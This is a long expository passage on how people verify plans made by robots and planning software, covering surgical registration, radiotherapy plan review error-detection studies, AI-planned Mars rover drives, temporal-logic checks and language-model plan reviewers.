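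Some people may need an overlay only while learning. *Assisting MoCap-Based Teleoperation of Robot Arm using Augmented Reality Visualisations* (2025) tested a virtual arm as a guide for people who steered a robot by moving their own arm. The virtual arm had no significant effect on how long they took to match a target posture. Thirteen participants found it helpful, and six said it helped them learn the controls at the beginning.

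### Choosing among alternatives

The surgeon using the suturing robot STAR chose between a plan with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners. Seeing both may prompt a surgeon to consider whether the corners need more support, while seeing a single plan would not. Showing alternatives is therefore a good way to find out whether the robot's goal differs from the surgeon's.

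Comparing alternative plans is a poor way to find a fault they share. STAR's software based both plans on the same image of the tissue and the same 3 mm stitch spacing, so a surgeon who wanted closer stitches would not have found a suitable plan by comparing them. Having a choice may also lead people to ask which plan is better without asking whether either is good enough.

Designers could make the alternative plans differ where the software's estimate of the operator's preference is least certain, for example by offering 2 mm and 3 mm spacing. They could also highlight the differences so that the operator doesn't have to read all 40 lines of two 20-step plans.

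### When a sound plan looks wrong

Operators sometimes reject a sound plan because their picture of the task differs from the robot's. The robot can explain the difference, which researchers call model reconciliation, or choose a plan that the person expects, even if it costs more. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, describe both options mathematically. They use one model for the task as the robot represents it and another for the task as the person understands it. A common measure of how strange a plan looks is

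surprise = cost of the robot's plan in the person's model − cost of the best plan in the person's model

If the surprise is zero, the robot is doing what the person would expect. The robot's total cost is

total cost = cost of explaining + cost of the plan in the robot's model

A hospital robot might carry medicine to a ward by a short corridor, which takes 40 seconds, or a longer route, which takes 100. The robot has detected a bed blocking the short corridor, but the nurse who approves its plan thinks both routes are open. When the robot proposes the longer route, the nurse may reject the plan because it seems to waste 60 seconds.

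The nurse expects the robot to take the short corridor, but that plan would fail, so the robot has to explain. If reading "the short corridor is blocked" takes 5 seconds, the total time is 105 seconds. Once the nurse knows this, the long way is also the best plan in the nurse's model, and the surprise drops to zero. The smallest amount of information that achieves this is called a minimally complete explanation. It doesn't mention the bed blocking the corridor, because what blocks the corridor doesn't affect the best route.

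Now suppose somebody has moved the bed. The robot knows this, but the nurse still thinks the short corridor is blocked, so the robot's best plan, which is to go that way, looks impossible to the nurse. If the robot explains that the corridor is clear, the total is 45 seconds, compared with 100 if it takes the long way without comment. The robot should explain unless doing so would add more than 60 seconds, as it might if the nurse were busy with a patient. Zahedi and colleagues also allow compromises, in which the robot explains only part of the difference and its plan remains somewhat surprising.

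This method assumes that the robot's model and its estimate of the person's beliefs are both correct. If the robot has mistaken an open door for an obstacle, telling the nurse that the corridor is blocked makes a bad plan look good. A nurse who has just walked through the corridor could correct the robot, but one who hasn't been there has no reason to object. The explanation would be easier to check if it included the source and time of the robot's information, such as "camera, 20 minutes ago", but a minimally complete explanation would leave this out.

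Choosing the expected plan without comment can instead leave an error uncorrected, whether it is the person's or the robot's. If the robot takes the long way because the nurse expects it, nobody will find out that the nurse's beliefs about the corridor differ from the robot's data.

### An experiment with explanations and revisions

In their experiment with the ball-carrying robot, Chen and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge plans and trust the planner. Each of the 30 participants saw two written plans from each of four planners, in random order. One planner, a conventional search program using the planning language PDDL, produced only correct plans. The other three used GPT-4o, and half of their plans were correct.

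With the search program and the basic GPT-4o planner, participants accepted or rejected each plan and then learned whether it was right. With the third planner, they first read whether the plan was right and, if it was wrong, why. With the fourth, they chose one of two marked lines, GPT-4o rewrote the plan from that line, and they judged the result. They rated their trust on a scale of 1 to 7 before and after receiving the verdict, explanation or revision.

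| Planner | What participants saw before deciding | Correct decisions out of 2 | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search program | Plan only | 1.76 | 5.68 | 6.27 |
| GPT-4o | Plan only | 1.52 | 3.97 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o with explanation | Plan, verdict and explanation | 1.76 | No significant difference from GPT-4o alone | No significant difference from GPT-4o alone |
| GPT-4o with revision | Original and revised plan | 1.38 | 4.12 | 4.45 |

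The increase from 1.52 to 1.76 with explanations was statistically significant, but it does not support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that explanations improve people's accuracy. Participants who received explanations had already been told whether the plan was right, so anyone who believed the verdict could score 2 out of 2 without reading the plan. A fairer test would give people an explanation without a verdict, ask them to judge the plan, and count both the faulty plans they caught and the sound ones they rejected.

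The search program's score of 1.76 is also hard to compare with the others because all its plans were correct. A person who accepted every plan would have scored 2 with the search program but 1 with the basic GPT-4o planner. The 1.76 means that participants wrongly rejected about 12% of the search program's plans.

Explanations did not significantly change trust. This seems reasonable, since half the plans were still wrong and the explanations often made this clear. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so the explanations are not evidence that GPT-4o could identify its own mistakes.

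When people could request a revision, their trust was slightly higher and their decisions slightly less accurate than with GPT-4o alone, but neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed a revised plan was a corrected one, although the same model had written both. This would be a worrying form of overtrust, but the comparison is not direct, because participants judged the revised plans rather than the originals.

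Frering and colleagues found a more encouraging result. When a robot's motion planner failed to find a path, explaining which constraints had caused the failure significantly improved both trust and task performance. An operator who knows the cause can try to fix it, for example by moving an obstacle, whereas Chen's participants could only accept or reject the plan.

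## Checking the inputs and the calculations

The preview of a bone cut looks just as convincing if the scan behind it belongs to another patient. To find faults that a display hides, someone has to check what went into the plan and what the software did with it, in this order:

1. Confirm the identity of the patient or workpiece, the units and the goal.
2. Confirm that the robot's map matches the real body or workpiece.
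3. Recompute the most important numbers by an independent method.
4. Compare the result with the original request.

The order saves work, because there is no point in recalculating a plan for the wrong knee.

The best measurements of how well people check a machine's plan come from radiotherapy. Before treatment, a medical physicist (a specialist in radiation doses and equipment) reviews a computed plan of radiation beams. A machine, which in CyberKnife is a robot arm, then delivers the beams.

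### Identity, units and goal

Physicists at the Cleveland Clinic use a checklist that Xia, LaHurd and colleagues (2020) published in *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist*. The physicists confirm the part and side of the body to be treated, and check that the plan's dose and number of sessions match the prescription. They also compare the dates of the CT scan and the patient's planning appointment, which takes seconds and can reveal that the plan uses an old scan.

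The clinic discovered one units error only after it had happened. Its planning software uses a density threshold, normally 0.6 g/cm³, to decide where the patient's body ends and the air begins. A planner could accidentally change the unit to CT number, the brightness scale of a CT scan. The screen would still show 0.6, so a reviewer who checked only the number would miss the error. But the threshold would now correspond to a different density, and the calculated dose could be wrong.

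To check the goal, the reviewer needs a source outside the planning software. If somebody enters a dose of 66 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) instead of 60, the software will show 66 everywhere. The reviewer can catch the mistake only by checking the dose against the doctor's prescription or the clinic's written protocol.

### Matching the map to the bone

A plan for bone surgery gives positions in a scan, and the surgeon uses registration to match these to positions in the operating room, where the robot moves. With TSolution One, the successor to ROBODOC, the surgeon first clamps the leg rigidly to the robot using pins in the thigh bone and shin bone, as Liow, Chin and colleagues (2017) describe in *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty*. The surgeon then touches landmarks on each bone with a probe that records their positions, and the software fits the scan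 to those positions.

A common way to do this is to look for the rotation R and shift t that bring the touched points closest to the bone's surface in the scan. If pᵢ is a touched point and qᵢ is the nearest point on that surface after the move, the software minimises

E = √(average of |R·pᵢ + t − qᵢ|²)

E is the typical gap that remains. *Individualized alignment in total knee arthroplasty using image-based robotic assistance* describes a knee robot protocol in which the surgeon touches 40 points on each bone and the overall error must be below 0.5 mm. The MAKO robot also uses 40 points per bone, and Dretakis and Koutserimpas (2024), in *Pitfalls with the MAKO Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty*, advise touching them lightly. A probe pushed into soft, worn cartilage records a point below the real surface.

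E can be small even when the match is wrong. If all the points lay on a smooth, round stretch of bone, the software could slide or turn the scan along it with hardly any change in E. So the points have to be spread out.

A surgeon can also misidentify particular landmarks even when the surface match is good. *Accuracy of surgeon-derived versus CT-based bony landmark registration during robotic-assisted TKA* (Kikkuri, 2024) tested this in 84 patients. After a registration with an error below 0.2 mm, the surgeon touched named landmarks by sight and feel. Two of these, the bony bumps on either side of the lower thigh bone, define a line that helps set the rotation of the implant. The surgeon's line differed from the one in the CT scan by as much as 9.7 degrees. The bumps are only about 8 cm apart, so touching one 5 mm off turns the line by about 3.6 degrees. On a 40 cm line, such as from hip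 to knee, the same slip would cause an error of only 0.7 degrees.

Landmarks matter most with robots that work without a scan. One such knee robot, VELYS, builds its model of the leg from the points the surgeon touches. The surgeon then validates these landmarks to within 0.2 mm, according to *Intraoperative landmarking errors and their avoidance in robotic‐assisted total knee arthroplasty* (Aichmair, Graichen and colleagues, 2026). If the display shows them in red instead of green, the surgeon must touch them again.

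### When the match is lost

MAKO and VELYS follow each bone using a tracker pinned to it, which can slip after registration. To detect this, the surgeon marks a checkpoint on the bone and touches it again before cutting. If the distance between the checkpoint and the tracker has changed, one of them has moved.

According to Aichmair and colleagues, some surgeons put the checkpoint on the clamp that holds the tracker, where it is quick to find. The checkpoint then moves with the tracker, so the check passes even if both have shifted a long way. Aichmair and colleagues recommend a point on the bone, well away from the pins.

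If a tracker loosens before the first cut, the surgeon can fix it firmly and register again. The options are worse after a cut. Dretakis and Koutserimpas suggest trying to restore the tracker's original position, while Aichmair and colleagues strongly recommend finishing with manual instruments if the clamp has let the tracker shift.

Registration sometimes fails altogether. *Mid-to Long-Term Survival of Total Knee Arthroplasty in Hemophilic Arthropathy*, a study of knees damaged by haemophilia, reports six robotic operations that surgeons completed by hand because the bone was too deformed to have the required points. *Do robot-related complications influence 1 year reoperations and other clinical outcomes* reports that surgeons using a spine robot called Renaissance switched to freehand in 7 of 406 patients after registration failed. Some of these patients had very thin bone, and others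 were obese, which made the X-ray images poor.

Stopping has its own risks. Liow and colleagues abandoned the robot in 10% of their knee operations, for all reasons combined, and 3.2% of patients needed early repeat surgery because of technical errors that followed. In one case, the shin component ended up too far to the side and had to be replaced after 20 months. It is better to find the problem early, but *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* lists a series of 22 abandoned operations in which ten had already reached the milling stage.

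A registration can also pass every check and still be followed by consistent errors in the cuts. In *Bone Cuts Accuracy of a System for Total Knee Arthroplasty*, Cosendey, Stanovici and colleagues (2021) had three surgeons use TSolution One on 30 artificial knees. Every cut was accurate to within 3 mm and 3 degrees, but the cuts in the thigh bone were typically 1.6 mm too high, with little variation between knees. In *The usability of robotic-assisted systems for total knee arthroplasty can be improved* (2025), the team tested a newer version and found different biases, including left shin cuts typically rotated outwards by 2.4 degrees. They suggest adjusting the calibration or registration. If the registration method is the cause, repeating it would probably reproduce the bias, but measuring the finished cut would reveal it.

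### Recomputing the numbers

A recalculation is most useful if it takes a different route from the original. A robot's planner usually starts from where the hand should be and works out the joint angles. The checker can go the other way, which is easier. Take a flat arm with two joints, an upper section 400 mm long and a forearm 300 mm long. If the shoulder angle is θ₁ and the elbow angle is θ₂, the hand is at

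x = 400·cos θ₁ + 300·cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = 400·sin θ₁ + 300·sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

Suppose the hand has to reach a hole at x = 500 mm, y = 300 mm, and the planner proposes 2.5 degrees for the shoulder and 68.0 degrees for the elbow. According to the formulas, these angles would put the hand at x = 499.8 mm, y = 300.2 mm, which is close enough for many jobs. With the elbow at 58.0 degrees instead, the hand would end up at about x = 547 mm, y = 279 mm, some 52 mm from the hole.

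This check catches a mistake in the planner's calculation, but it would pass even if somebody had moved the workpiece, because both calculations use the same position for the hole. It would also pass if a technician had fitted a longer gripper without updating the software, because both use 300 mm as the gripper length. Measuring with a camera or a ruler would reveal either problem.

In radiotherapy, a second program recalculates the dose. Physicists at the Cleveland Clinic check that the two results agree within set limits, including one of 5%. The planning software sends the plan's settings to the second program, so any wrong setting in the plan carries over to the recalculation.

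The last step is to compare the result with the request. A reviewer should decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, because people are tempted to excuse a difference once they have seen it. This comparison can work well when both numbers are easy to find. In an experiment with deliberately faulty plans, physicists noticed 92% of the differences between the planned dose and the prescribed one.

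### How many errors physicists catch

Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) describe that experiment in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness*. They put 17 errors into six mock patient charts, choosing errors that had scored highest for frequency and severity in real incident records. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they normally would, with at least six reviewing each chart. This gave 113 chances for a physicist to catch an error. The physicists caught the error in 67% of these cases (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%).

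| Seeded error | Share caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre in the X-ray-like image made from the scan | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose differs from prescribed dose | 92% | 67–99% |
| Invalid quality assurance test | 85% | 58–96% |
| Wrong isocentre position in the planning software | 38% | 18–64% |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |

The isocentre is the point in the body around which the machine aims its beams. Physicists nearly always noticed a wrong isocentre in the image but usually missed it in the planning software. Nobody noticed the wrong CT scan. The wide interval implies only about six observations, so the true detection rate may well be above zero, but the result is still worrying because a wrong scan undermines everything calculated from it.

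In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012) collected 4,407 incident reports from two clinics, none involving harm to a patient. They picked out the 292 that could have been most serious, along with 30 minor ones, and judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each problem. A physicist's review before treatment could have detected 63%, and no other single check reached 50%. Seven checks together could have detected 97%, and adding more made no difference.

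These figures measure the share of errors that a check could have caught, whether or not the person doing it would have noticed them, though other papers often cite them as the share that reviewers did catch. If a review covers 63% of errors and the reviewer notices 67% of those, it catches about 42% overall. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different sets of errors, but it shows why 63% may be optimistic for a single review.

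Records from everyday practice show a lower detection rate than the experiment. In an earlier study by Gopan's team, physicists caught only 38% of the errors they could have found at plan review, according to *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy using automated plan check*. That figure may be too low, because a physicist who fixes an error on the spot may not bother to report it. The experiment's 67% may be too high if people read mock charts more carefully than real ones.

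Reviewers still find many errors. In *Proton Plan Error Detection by Physics Review Using a Standardized Checklist*, Papanikolaou, Liu and colleagues examined 89 proton-beam treatment plans. Physicists using a 49-item checklist found 28 errors in 20 of the plans and corrected them before treatment. Most of the errors concerned scheduling or documentation, and the most serious was a wrong isocentre. If the physicists caught 67% of the errors, as in the experiment, they missed about 14.

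### Reviewing plans that software generates

The Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA) is software for clinics in low- and middle-income countries, developed at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. A person enters the prescription and uploads a CT scan, and the software outlines the organs and calculates a radiation plan. This gives people fewer chances to make a mistake, but also fewer chances to notice one.

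Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) tested three of the RPA's approval steps in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*. They told participants they were testing the software's usability and didn't mention the deliberate errors.

In the first test, four trainee doctors compared treatment requests with prescriptions and caught 75% of the errors. Two missed that the request listed the wrong lymph nodes. They found the list of nodes too condensed, so the developers listed the left and right sides of the body separately. Five new trainees then caught every error.

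In the second test, five radiation therapists (the staff who operate the machines) reviewed CT scans. Four caught all three errors. The fifth described every error aloud but was distracted and approved all the scans anyway. Judging by the approval record alone, this therapist would appear to have missed all three errors.

In the third test, physicists approved the outlines of organs and targets. After the first session exposed a software bug, the researchers fixed it and gave the remaining physicists five patients each, one of whom had slices missing from an outline. None of these physicists noticed the missing slices. They mostly saw the step as something they had to do to move the plan along, and some did not feel entitled to question a doctor's outlines. They still rated their confidence in using the software at 4 out of 5.

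A checklist can remind people what to look for. In *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy* (2022), Nealon, Court and colleagues had eight physicists each review ten RPA plans, half of them faulty. Two weeks later, the physicists reviewed ten more plans with a 90-item checklist. They caught 27 of 40 errors (68%) without the checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with it. The difference was statistically significant, but everyone used the checklist second, so practice may explain part of it.

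Most of the physicists complained that the list was too long, and the researchers cut it to 18 items. They then randomly assigned 14 trainee physicists to work with or without it. Those without the list caught 21 of 40 errors (53%), and those with it caught 21 of 30 (70%). This difference was not statistically significant. The paper also gives an average of 2.9 out of five errors caught without the list, which would be 58%, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

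The checklist helped physicists most in catching doses set too high or too low overall, with detection rising from 25% to 75%. It did little for trainees when the treated area did not match the intended one. None caught the mismatch without the list, and only 17% did with it. People can follow a checklist's instruction to compare two areas, but they still need to know what the correct area looks like.

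### The 2026 hazard study

In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated* (September 2026), Court, Douglas and colleagues tested a newer RPA prototype that plans the whole prostate treatment once the user enters the dose and the margins. A margin is the extra rim around the target that allows for movement and imprecise positioning.

The researchers made plans for 20 patients and entered wrong data for five of them. Some of these five plans used a dose of 66 gray instead of 60. Four used a margin of 3 mm in every direction instead of the protocol's 4 mm behind the prostate, 6 mm in other directions and 5 mm around the lymph nodes. Five physicists reviewed every plan. They had the protocol with the correct values, but not the form on which the user had entered the wrong ones.

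The physicists caught 80% of the wrong doses, according to the paper, and never questioned a correct one. (The text counts three wrong doses and the table of patients only two. On the table's count, they caught seven out of ten.)

They did much worse with margins. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also flagged many correct plans.

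| Physicist | Wrong margins caught (of 4) | Correct margins flagged as wrong (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

The number of false alarms follows from the specificities in the paper (13%, 31% and 63%), which are the shares of correct plans that each of the three physicists did not flag. Physicist A flagged 18 of the 20 plans, which is hardly better than flagging all of them. Of the three physicists' 43 warnings, only 12 were right.

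False alarms at this rate can cost more than missed errors. In the earlier example, a check that caught 60% of faults and wrongly rejected 5% of sound plans paid for itself if a faulty plan would cost at least about $7,500. With the same costs, a check that catches every fault but wrongly rejects 65% of sound plans, the average rate for these three physicists, pays for itself only if a faulty plan would cost at least about $10,400.

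The physicists found margins hard to measure because a margin is a three-dimensional shell around an organ that is sometimes small. Two used an on-screen measuring tool. One rebuilt the margins in the clinic's own planning software, which draws them slightly differently from the RPA, and such small differences led to false alarms. Court and colleagues think two programs should agree to within 1 mm. A reviewer who allowed for that difference could still detect a 3 mm margin that should be 6 mm, but could not reliably detect one that should be 4 mm.

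Two attempts to help the reviewers made no difference. For half of the patients, each target's name included either "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin", but the reviewers paid little attention to the names. The researchers later added a 5 mm reference outline for the other half, and the physicists raised just as many false alarms.

Checking the dose would not have exposed the wrong margins, because the software had used them both to plan the treatment and to define the target used to check the dose. The plans were supposed to give at least 57 gray to 98% of the prostate target. They typically gave 59.0 gray to 98% of the target as drawn, but only 56.2 gray to 98% of the correct, larger target.

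The test involved only five physicists from one hospital, and withholding the request form made their task harder than necessary. Court and colleagues withheld it because reviewers often don't read such documents. They are now adding default margins to the RPA, and a warning when someone changes them, so that fewer errors reach the reviewer. Software can also make routine comparisons itself. After the Cleveland Clinic introduced automatic checks, reported errors fell from 3.4 to 1.5 per 100 plans, although the clinic was also improving its paperwork and checklists over the same period.

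### The arithmetic of several checks

Suppose each check catches 63% of faults, so it misses 37%. If the checks are independent, a second one catches 63% of whatever the first missed. Three checks miss 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%, so together they catch 95%. In general, n independent checks that each catch a share d together catch

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If the checks differ, their miss rates multiply in the same way. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* cites a study in which traditional weekly chart rounds, where staff discuss patients' plans together, caught 55% of simulated errors. If these rounds were independent of a physicist's review that catches 67%, the two together would catch 1 − 0.33 × 0.45, or about 85%.

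Checks are rarely independent. If 20% of faults are invisible to every reviewer because all of them work from the same wrong scan, a single check must catch about 79% of the visible faults to catch 63% overall. The second column of figures shows the effect of adding more checks of this kind.

| Number of checks | Caught if independent | Caught if 20% of faults are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
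| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 86% | 76% |
| 3 | 95% | 79% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% |

The two cases give the same result with one check, but with three checks the shared blind spot leaves about four times as many faults undetected. Adding more checks cannot raise the share of faults detected above 80%. Ford and colleagues found a similar but higher limit, with their combined checks levelling off at 97%.

A blind spot can also hide from people who try to measure it. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores in a radiation oncology*, estimate how good a check is by doing it twice. If both rounds catch the same share d of the faults that reach them, and they find N₁ and then N₂ faults, then

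d = 1 − N₂/N₁

Kim's team found eight dose calculation errors in the first round at their clinic and two in the second, which gives a detection rate of 75% and suggests that both rounds missed about one error. This rate is too high if there are errors that neither round can detect. Suppose there are 100 faults, half of them are undetectable in either round, and each round catches 80% of the rest. The first round finds 40 and the second finds 8. The same calculation gives 80%, although the first round caught only 40% of the faults. Kim's team also mention a clinic where a second review found no errors, which might mean that the first review caught everything or that both reviews missed the same errors.

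Reviewers can also weaken layered checks by taking less care because someone else has already checked the plan or will check it later. The physicists who approved incomplete outlines in the RPA test regarded outlines as the doctors' responsibility. If the doctors had relied on the physicists' approval, both groups would have approved the outlines without either checking them properly.

A new source of information can help more than another careful reviewer. In the example with the blind spot, a fourth check of the same kind would raise detection by less than one percentage point. A crude check that caught only half of the faults from the wrong scan, and nothing else, would raise it by ten points. Comparing the date on the scan with the date of the patient's appointment might be enough to catch that many.

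## Testing the plan in simulation, by automatic checkers and in trial runs

Engineers can tell that a scan is old by comparing dates, but to see what the robot will do with a plan, they run the plan in software and, where they can, slowly on the real machine. They can also have a program check whether the plan breaks any rules. Simulation matters most when nobody can rehearse the job or stop the robot in time, as with a rover on Mars.

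### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 m and then 246 m along routes that an AI model had planned. Human drivers normally plan the routes by studying the terrain and sketching a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart, where the rover starts on new instructions. These were the first AI-planned drives on another world, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). A small JPL team had spent three weeks trying generative AI on some of the lab's operational tasks (NASA JPL, 2025).

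The engineers gave the model, Anthropic's Claude, images from orbit, slope data and what they had learned from years of driving the rover. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised and revised its waypoints. Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format from an earlier Mars mission.

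The engineers then ran the commands through the rover's digital twin, a detailed software copy for testing commands before sending them. They checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings a rover sends back about its own condition. According to NASA JPL, they did this to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the way.

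JPL's drivers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Where it ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, they divided it more precisely than Claude had, because they had ground-level pictures that showed the ripples more clearly and that Claude had not received. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did Spirit in 2009. For the second drive, the drivers set the opening stretch themselves, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead, according to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*. The drivers therefore had some images that Claude lacked, although NASA JPL writes that the AI used the same images and data as human planners.

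### What the simulation could find

A simulation like this one can reveal a command that the flight software would reject, or a waypoint on a slope that the elevation data shows is too steep, but not a sand ripple that is missing from its map. The published accounts don't specify which map the digital twin used or whether it flagged anything on these routes, so it is unclear whether Claude's original path through the corridor would have passed. If the twin used an orbital map, the half a million variables computed from it contained no more information about the sand than the map did. Claude's criticism of its own waypoints had the same limit, and the drivers could improve the route because they had other pictures.

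The rover also had some protection while it was moving. Its self-driving software, AutoNav, photographs the terrain, maps the hazards and steers between waypoints. The drivers had marked "keep-in zones" on the map, and AutoNav could choose paths only inside them. Because AutoNav chose the path, the rover's track differed somewhat from the planned line. The two successful drives are good evidence for the combination of Claude's waypoints, the drivers' changes and AutoNav, but they can't show how Claude's route would have fared without the changes and AutoNav.

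The Perseverance rover's drivers can replay a drive in a program called Caspian, which draws the paths the rover was considering at each moment. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that they use it to understand why the rover chose one path over the others.

It is unclear whether the team has used an AI-planned route since the two December drives. Those drives make up about 1% of the just over 45 km that Perseverance had driven by 11 October 2026. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) describes the waypoints as "selected by rover planners on Earth", which could include waypoints that an AI model suggested and a person accepted. The engineers estimated that Claude would halve the time they spend on route planning, but two drives are too few to confirm this.

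### Slippery ground and uncertain speed

Even a perfect map of the terrain's shape doesn't show how well the wheels will grip. A rover standing on a slope starts to slide when the tangent of the slope's angle exceeds the coefficient of friction, μ. The rover holds on slopes of up to about 27 degrees if μ is 0.5, but only up to about 22 degrees if μ is 0.4. If a simulation assumes 0.5 and the real value is 0.4, it would pass a 24-degree slope on which the rover would slide. Loose sand is worse, because a turning wheel also digs itself in.

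*Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) makes the same criticism of planning from geometry alone and tries to address it with data from past drives. It introduces a dataset covering about 500 Martian days and 45 km of Perseverance's driving, with camera images and estimates of tilt and slip. The researchers trained a model on Martian driving data to estimate from images how easily a rover can cross the ground. They then tested it, without further training, on a rover on Earth with similar weight and mobility.

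Engineers can also simulate a plan many times with different assumptions. Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, for an imaginary lunar rover modelled on NASA's VIPER. The rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites, explore along at least 190 m of track and reach its exit. Drilling takes 16.5 hours, which leaves 7.5 for driving. The rover's speed is uncertain because its wheels may slip, its navigation may err, or a signal may arrive late. The software therefore simulates the plan repeatedly at random speeds and reports how often it succeeds and how long it takes for 50%, 90% or 99% of the runs to finish.

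A single simulated run at average speed can fail to show a serious risk. Suppose the driving takes 6.5 hours on average, and a simulation at that speed finishes with an hour to spare. If the driving time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one hour, about 16% of runs will be late.

If a plan succeeds in all of n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that a plan fails less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure, and the result applies only to the simulated world. If the simulation assumes speeds that are too high, the 1% figure will underestimate how often the plan fails in the real world.

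Ho and colleagues added a language model that explains the results to the mission's scientists and can rerun the planner under conditions they choose, but cannot overrule it. In the team's tests, 90.9% of the model's answers were faithful to the planner's output. Because roughly one in eleven was not, a scientist who has to accept a risk of running late should probably read the size of that risk directly from the simulation's output.

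### Rules about order

However many simulations engineers run, they try only some of the things that could happen. Certain rules ought to hold in all of them, such as "never cut before the clip is closed". A task model's preconditions can express some of these rules, but engineers often write rules about order separately, in linear temporal logic (LTL). It adds three main operators to the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨):

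- G(p): p is true at every step from now on.
- F(p): p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q: p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true.

A natural way to write the surgical rule is

¬cut U closed

or "no cutting until the clip is closed". Suppose a robot proposes to close the clip, reopen it to move it along the tube, cut the tube and withdraw the scissors. A checker goes through the plan one step at a time.

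| Step | Is the clip closed when the step begins? | Does the robot cut? | ¬cut U closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Close the clip | No | No | Not yet satisfied |
| 2. Reopen the clip to move it | Yes | No | Satisfied |
| 3. Cut the tube | No | Yes | Already satisfied |
| 4. Withdraw the scissors | No | No | Already satisfied |

The plan passes, although the robot cuts a tube with an open clip on it. The formula only concerns the time before the clip first closes. A surgeon would want a different rule:

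G(¬cut ∨ closed)

This means at every step, either the robot isn't cutting or the clip is closed. The plan breaks this rule at step 3, and the checker can report that step to the operator. The second formula also allows a harmless plan in which the robot withdraws without clipping or cutting anything. The first would reject it because the clip never closes.

Checking a fixed list of steps takes one pass, but a behaviour tree or state machine allows many sequences, so a program called a model checker has to search every situation the robot could get into. With 20 yes-or-no facts there can be about a million combinations, and with 40 more than a trillion. Model checkers can avoid visiting each combination individually, but large models can still be too big for them to check.

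### What a formal check proves

If a model checker completes its search and finds no violation, it has proved that nothing the model allows can break the rule, which no number of successful simulations can do. The check is also easy to repeat, because an engineer writes the rule once and the software applies it to every plan.

The proof depends on the rule meaning what the surgeon intended, and the first formula above did not mean that. It also depends on the facts being right. If the robot's software records a half-closed clip as closed, the plan will satisfy the rule but the tube may still leak. Actions must also have only the effects that the model lists, and the robot must carry out the plan that the program checked. A checker also cannot apply a rule that nobody wrote, such as one against clipping and cutting the wrong duct.

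### A language model as reviewer

People leave out many rules because they seem too obvious to write down. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) gives the example of a robot that tries to pour water into an upside-down glass, and uses a language model to catch such mistakes in plans for household jobs.

VerifyLLM first has the model translate the description of the job into a temporal-logic formula. The model then goes through the plan one action at a time, looking at the actions on either side and at the facts named in the formula. It decides whether to keep the action, remove it, move it or insert a missing one before it, and the software repeats the process until the plan stops changing. One sample plan for making tea pours twice and leaves out the tea bag, and the corrected version adds the tea bag and pours once.

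Grigorev and colleagues compared VerifyLLM with three simpler ways of prompting a language model to improve a plan, using plans for 71 household instructions. They counted the differences between each result and a reference plan. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model from Meta, wrote the original plans. It also reviewed them in every row except the last.

| Reviewer | Missing actions per plan | Extra actions | Order errors |
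|---|---|---|---|
| None (original plans) | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| Looks at neighbouring pairs of actions | 10.38 | 11.40 | 19.04 |
| Reasons step by step | 10.38 | 9.35 | 16.80 |
| Reasons over a longer stretch of the plan | 10.38 | 13.47 | 22.84 |
| VerifyLLM with Llama | 11.18 | 9.13 | 15.12 |
| VerifyLLM with Claude | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |

The three simpler methods made the plans worse on every measure. VerifyLLM with Llama reduced order errors by 8% but left more actions missing. Most of the improvement came from switching to Claude, so comparing the last row with the simpler methods mainly compares a stronger model with a weaker one.

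The temporal logic contributed little. When the researchers removed it and kept Claude, order errors rose only from 9.47 to 9.80. The formulas may be part of the reason. For "heat water, add tea, serve", the paper's example formula is

F(heat water) ∧ F(add tea) ∧ F(serve)

The formula requires each action to happen at some point but doesn't fix the order, so a robot could serve the tea before heating the water. VerifyLLM also uses conventional software only to check that the formula is grammatical, not to test the plan against it. The language model judges the plan, and its verdict is not a proof in the way a model checker's result is.

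The figure of ten missing actions per plan comes from harsh scoring. A sensible plan that differs from the reference counts as wrong, and order errors come from comparing the two plans position by position. If a plan leaves out the first of eight different steps and gets the rest right, it has one missing action and seven order errors. The models were also small or are now old, and a current one would probably do considerably better.

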